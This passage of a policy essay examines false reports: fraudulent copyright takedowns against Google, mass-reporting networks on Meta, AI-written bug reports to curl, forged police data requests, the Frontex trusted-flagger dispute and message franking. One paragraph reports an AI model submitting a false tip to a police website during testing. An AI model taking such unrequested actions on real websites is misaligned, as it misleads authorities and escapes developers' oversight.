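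Google removed many of the pages anyway. It describes the total as "a significant number" in one paragraph of the complaint and apparently as all 117,000 in another. The worst-hit business had more than 35,000 addresses reported between August and December 2022. The business and its sellers lost over $5 million in revenue. It was also a large advertiser, so Google lost $2 million to $3 million.

Google doesn't explain what first made it suspicious. Its investigators traced the accounts to the two men and checked the American addresses of their supposed companies. They found private homes and unrelated businesses, where nobody had heard of the companies. Google also linked one of the men to an account that had posted a YouTube video about the scheme.

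The men never responded, so no court tested these allegations. In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), Judge Davila gave Google a default judgment and permanently barred the men from sending false notices or opening Google accounts. Google did not ask for money, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. The order came almost two years after the worst of the attack, and it will be hard to enforce against people who live abroad and use false names.

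The oath that American copyright notices require evidently didn't stop the men in Vietnam, but it did stop the Oxford researchers who tested web hosts in 2003. In the Das NETTZ interviews, a declaration put off someone who feared making an honest mistake. An oath may therefore deter honest reporters more often than determined liars.

### Suing people who send false notices

American law lets victims of knowingly false copyright notices claim damages, but they rarely win. Straight Pride UK used a notice to remove a post by a blogger, Hotham, from a site run by Automattic. Hotham and Automattic sued. The law firm Finnegan reports that a magistrate judge awarded $960 for Hotham's time, $1,860 for Automattic's staff time and $22,264 for legal fees. Legal fees made up 89% of the total, so Hotham could hardly have afforded to sue for his own $960 alone.

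Winning doesn't guarantee payment either. In a 2020 case, the court awarded an online shop $52,000 in fees and costs, on top of damages, against a sender of false notices. Goldman, in *A 512(f) Case Leads to a Rare Damages Award*, calls this one of the largest awards of its kind but doubts that the shop will ever collect anything. The games company Bungie did better against a man who admitted sending notices without authority, and they soon settled. *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* describes such wins as so rare that each one is noteworthy.

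Many victims of false complaints never go to court. Google has described a self-declared candidate for political office in Egypt who filed a copyright complaint against two pages on Egyptian news sites. A news site in that position mainly needs the search company to notice that the complaint makes no sense.

A company could use false reports against a rival's AI account in much the same way. Suppose two firms sell customer-service chatbots built on the same provider's model, and one falsely tells the provider that the other's chatbot is defrauding people. Google removed individual T-shirt pages, but if the provider suspends the accused firm's account, the firm's whole product stops working.

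The provider can check an accusation by reading what the accused firm's chatbot told customers, if it still has the conversations. This is a big advantage over Google, which had no way to look up who owned the slogan on a T-shirt. The provider could also ask the firm for an explanation before acting, but if the accusation is true, this warns the fraudster and lets the fraud continue for a few more days.

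Google also sued the men for breach of contract, because its form requires an account and they had accepted its terms when they opened theirs. An AI provider that required reporters to open an account could sue over false reports on the same grounds. But victims would then have to agree to a contract with the company whose system someone had used against them, and some would refuse.

### Hundreds of complaints about one person

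In December 2021 Meta disclosed that it had removed a mass-reporting network in Vietnam that targeted activists and other critics of the government. Its members sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against their targets, mostly from real and duplicate accounts (Gleicher 2021, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*). Many of them also set up fake accounts in a target's name and then reported the real account as the impostor, according to FX Empire's *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*. Gleicher does not say how large the network was or how many activists lost their accounts.

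The following year, Meta counted about 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages in a similar network in Indonesia (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022, *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report*). The people behind them falsely reported others, mainly in the country's Wahhabi Muslim community, for hate speech, terrorism, bullying and impersonation. When they posted about their targets, they replaced letters with numbers to avoid detection.

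Meta doesn't explain how it found either network, but the Indonesian one evidently discussed its targets on Facebook, where Meta's investigators could look. An AI provider would rarely have that advantage, because people planning a campaign against a chatbot user would probably organise it on a social network or messaging app, and the provider would see only the complaints.

Many genuine complaints can also arrive at once, so Meta's investigators identified members of mass-reporting networks by hand to avoid punishing innocent users. Grouping complaints by account saves an AI provider some of this work, but a reviewer who has seen 39 complaints without useful details may not read the fortieth, which may be the only one with something useful, such as a payment address.

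Private chatbot accounts are harder to attack this way than Facebook profiles, because strangers can't see them and usually can't identify them. Public custom GPTs and apps built on a model are easier targets. So are people known to use a particular chatbot, such as a dissident who has mentioned using one for translation. The Chinese operators whose status reports OpenAI found had already filed false complaints against dissidents on social media, so they might well try the same with AI companies.

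When several people report an account on the messaging app Signal, the app checks that a human is using it, according to *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). This is gentler than suspension, and an innocent target loses only a few seconds. An AI provider could similarly respond to unproven complaints with an automated check of the account's recent activity. This wouldn't satisfy someone who had reported a real emergency, so the provider would need a faster route for threats to life, which people making false reports would presumably try to use.

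### AI-written bug reports

The best-documented flood of machine-written reports hit curl, a free program for transferring data with an estimated 30 billion installations. The reports were about software flaws, and most of the senders seem to have wanted money or credit. But the curl project tried several defences in public, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, recorded how they worked.

curl began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. During 2025 it received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He tried banning people, but anyone he banned could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped a little. As Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced,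 the project stopped paying at the end of January.

By April the invented flaws had almost disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that 15% to 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood. Almost every report still involved AI. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools. Ending the payments may also have helped, but the two changes came within a few months of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

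The number of good reports caused a different problem. In his weekly email of 18 May, Stenberg wrote that curl had received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it had once received in two months. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost all his days on them. Even when 16% of reports were confirmed, developers had to investigate about six to find one vulnerability.

In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would handle no security reports in July except those from customers with paid support contracts. He expected a backlog in August, but in his email of 8 August he counted only seven reports in the first week, one of which described a real vulnerability of low severity. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he couldn't yet tell whether attackers had taken advantage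 of it.

An AI provider can't close its reporting form for a month the way a software project can. A software flaw that can't be reported in July will still be there in August, and someone else may well find it. But a victim of AI misuse who finds the form closed may never come back, and whoever made the picture they wanted to report can carry on all month.

Since late October, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that more people can help assess them. In November it received 45 reports at once from Anthropic, whose scanning service it had joined voluntarily. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the developers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and treated 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality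 but thinks they classify far too many problems as vulnerabilities.

### Why false misuse reports may be harder to stop

Better AI models could improve bug reports for open-source software such as curl, because a model can run the program, check whether the flaw exists and include a demonstration. But a model writing a report of AI misuse can't check whether a pharmacist in Ghent agreed to appear in a picture with a slimming pill, or search OpenAI's logs to see who made the picture. Better models may therefore make invented reports of misuse more convincing without making them less common.

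Language models shift the work from the people writing reports to the people reviewing them. The French helpline e-Enfance needs at least an hour to prepare a removal request, which a reviewer can probably read in ten minutes. As long as reports take longer to write than to read, a few people can't easily overwhelm a team of reviewers. But a model can write hundreds of different reports in the time a person needs to read one, and these wouldn't share the repeated wording that exposed the spam on the VOICE hotline.

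Rejecting every report that looks AI-written would be a mistake. If the curl project had done this, it would have lost real vulnerability reports along with the invented ones. In misuse reporting, such a filter would reject reports from people who use a chatbot because they don't write the provider's language well or find it painful to describe what happened.

False reports made for money will probably be less of a problem than they were for curl's bug bounty, because AI providers don't generally pay people who report misuse. Paying them would be unwise, since it would attract reports from people who haven't seen any misuse.

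False reports can be made without anyone intending to deceive. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October, in its report on unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. The police had marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune, they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

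This was a single tip, and it seems to have done little damage. But the sender was a model, and the usual penalties, such as perjury charges, don't deter models. The developer has to prevent such reports, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An agency that receives tips could help by asking whether software submitted them, though curl's experience suggests that dishonest people wouldn't admit it.

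### Forged police requests and the dispute over Frontex

Companies usually answer the police faster than the public, which gives people a reason to impersonate the police. In an emergency data request, an officer asks for a user's details without a court order because someone's life may be in danger. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses the year before to hackers who forged such requests. The hackers had broken into police email systems, so checking the sender's address would not have exposed them.

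An AI provider has more to lose from a forged request because it may hold years of someone's private conversations. It can protect itself by phoning the police force on a number from an independent directory before handing anything over. The call takes a few minutes, a delay that could matter if the threat is real, and a small police station may not answer at night.

Frontex, the EU's border agency, is a genuine authority, but people disagree about whether it should have a priority channel at all. On 27 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a monitoring centre within Frontex that would search public social media posts, report illegal ones to platforms and apply for trusted flagger status. Jahangir explains that Frontex could also ask national authorities to order platforms to remove posts or hand over information about users.

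The Commission argues that smuggling networks use social media to coordinate unauthorised border crossings, and that Frontex needs the centre to counter them. It also argues that the proposal keeps notices distinct from orders, because platforms would still decide how to respond to Frontex's notices.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and 27 other organisations want the Commission to withdraw these powers. In a letter that Jahangir quotes, they predict that platforms will treat Frontex's notices as "proxy takedown orders". They also doubt that national authorities would judge the agency's requests independently. Gullo (2026), in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*, adds that Frontex has failed to protect people from serious rights abuses. Another concern is that the centre would monitor disinformation-related content, much of which is legal.

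The critics' best evidence is the Commission's own draft guidelines of May 2026, which recommend that authorities able to order removals "should not commingle such powers with the trusted flagger status". As an example of good practice, they describe a regulator refusing the status to such an authority. The literal wording may not cover Frontex, which could only ask others to issue orders. But a platform that rejected a notice from Frontex would know that an order might follow, which is the kind of confusion the guidelines are meant to prevent. The guidelines are not binding, and this part could still change.

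This channel doesn't exist yet, so nobody has abused it. The Commission could meet the main objection by letting Frontex send priority notices or request orders, but not both.

AI providers should be even more careful than platforms about giving public authorities priority. To check a report about a chatbot user, a provider may have to read private conversations, whereas a platform checking a public post looks at something anyone can see. Providers could require a legal order unless someone is in danger, and publish how many requests they get from each authority. Requiring an order would make some honest officers wait longer for help with real crimes.

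### Proving that someone sent a message

Many reporters have only a screenshot, which is easy to fake. Wang and colleagues, who interviewed five moderators and seven users of the chat service Discord, note that a user can forge a conversation by copying someone's name and profile picture. Victims therefore have to choose between handing over more of their private messages and not being believed.

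The problem is worse on services with end-to-end encryption, where the company can't read the messages it carries and so can't check a reported message against its own copy. Message franking, named after the mark a post office puts on a letter, solves this by letting the company verify that a reported message was really sent. Facebook introduced it for encrypted chats in 2016.

1. The sender's app picks a random one-time key, k, and combines it with the message, m, to calculate a short code, c = H(k, m). It puts k inside the encrypted message and attaches c to the outside.
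2. The company can't read the message, but it can see c. It uses a secret key of its own, s, to calculate a stamp, t = M(s, c, sender, recipient, time), and passes everything on.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message, finds k and recalculates c. If the result doesn't match the code on the outside, the app rejects the message.
4. If the recipient reports the message, the app sends m, k, c and t to the company. The company recalculates c from the message and checks its own stamp.

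Nobody can feasibly find two messages for which H gives the same code, so the recipient can't swap in a different message. Nobody can forge M's stamps without s, so the recipient can't invent a message that never passed through the service. The company learns a message's content only if someone reports that message.

Franking weakens deniability, a protection that some encrypted services offer. Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, define it as the guarantee that nobody, including the recipient, can prove who sent a message. With franking, the recipient can prove the sender's identity to the company. Outsiders still have to trust the company, because it holds s and could use it to stamp any message.

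A franked message can also mislead. Franking proves which account sent it, but somebody else may have been using that account, and the recipient can leave out earlier messages that would make an apparent threat look like a joke. Franking doesn't solve the problem of how much of a conversation to disclose, which Wang and colleagues treat as separate from proving that a message is real.

### When a provider's own logs can settle a report

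An AI provider can usually do without franking because it can read what its model wrote. If someone sends it a screenshot of a named user asking for help with a fraud, the provider can look for that conversation in the user's account. Finding it there verifies the report at least as well as franking would, because the log also shows what came before and after. If the log is complete and the conversation isn't there, the screenshot is probably fake.

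But logs are often incomplete. OpenAI keeps temporary chats for 30 days, so if someone makes a fake picture in one on 1 March and the victim finds it on 10 April, the record should be gone. Some business customers also have contracts under which the provider stores no prompts or answers. The operator of an app may have its own copies, but it may also be the suspect. So a provider that finds no matching conversation can't conclude from this that the user is innocent or that the reporter lied.

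Franking would not fill the gap, because it works only when the person who receives an abusive message has a reason to keep the proof and report it. Someone who misuses a chatbot receives the answer themselves, and can discard the proof before sending the text or picture to a victim.

A provider could instead delete the conversation and keep a coded fingerprint of each answer, along with the account and the time. A victim who had the exact text or file could then prove where it came from, but changing a word or cropping a picture would defeat a simple fingerprint. The provider would also be keeping a link between a person and a conversation it had promised to delete, so it would have to tell users and might not be allowed to do this at all.

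If any accusation is enough to make staff read someone's logged conversations, a flatmate with a grudge can violate that person's privacy with a false report, even if the account is never suspended. A provider can reduce the harm by searching automatically for the reported words and showing a reviewer only what matches, but reporters who can't quote anything exactly would get less help.

### What the defences cost honest reporters

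| Defence | Works best against | Main weakness | Cost to honest reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Senders with a known name and money | False names, senders abroad | Fear of punishment for a mistake |
| Suspending senders | People who keep sending false reports | New accounts | A busy hotline could lose access over a few errors |
| Authentication | Impersonation of victims or police | Hacked accounts | Delay and loss of anonymity |
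| Rate limits | Floods from a few accounts | Spreading reports over many accounts | Large cases need many submissions |
| Reporter scores | Senders with a long record of bad reports | Liars who build up a good record first | First-time reporters wait longer |
| Evidence rules | Invented cases | Forged files | Victims without the original file get nowhere |
| Appeals | Wrongful suspensions | Slow, and guilty users appeal too | The accused may learn who reported them |

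Rate limits would have made the T-shirt scheme harder. The men reported an average of 1,800 addresses from each of their 65 known accounts. If Google had let a new account report only 100 addresses until someone had checked its reports, they would have needed 1,170 accounts to report as many. But the same cap would have hindered a trusted flagger that had found a network of 600 fake pages, unless it already had an established account. Limits should therefore rise as a sender builds a good record, although this still puts a newcomer with one large, genuine case at a disadvantage.

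Whether to allow anonymous reports is harder to settle. A provider that knows who sent a report can ask follow-up questions and suspend people who repeatedly file false ones. But nearly half of harassment victims know their harasser, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite, so many have good reason to fear being identified. A hotline helps because it can check who people are and withhold their names from the provider, but it would need staff to do this, and few organisations have any to spare.

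Providers can reduce the burden of all these defences by requiring less proof for milder actions. An anonymous note with a screenshot could justify an automated search of the logs. Temporarily limiting an account could require a match in those logs or two independent reports, and closing it could require evidence checked by a second reviewer. Where someone's life may be in danger, the provider would have to act sooner and accept more mistakes. It should also hear appeals in those cases first, since winning an appeal three months later would do little for an activist who lost an account the day before a protest.
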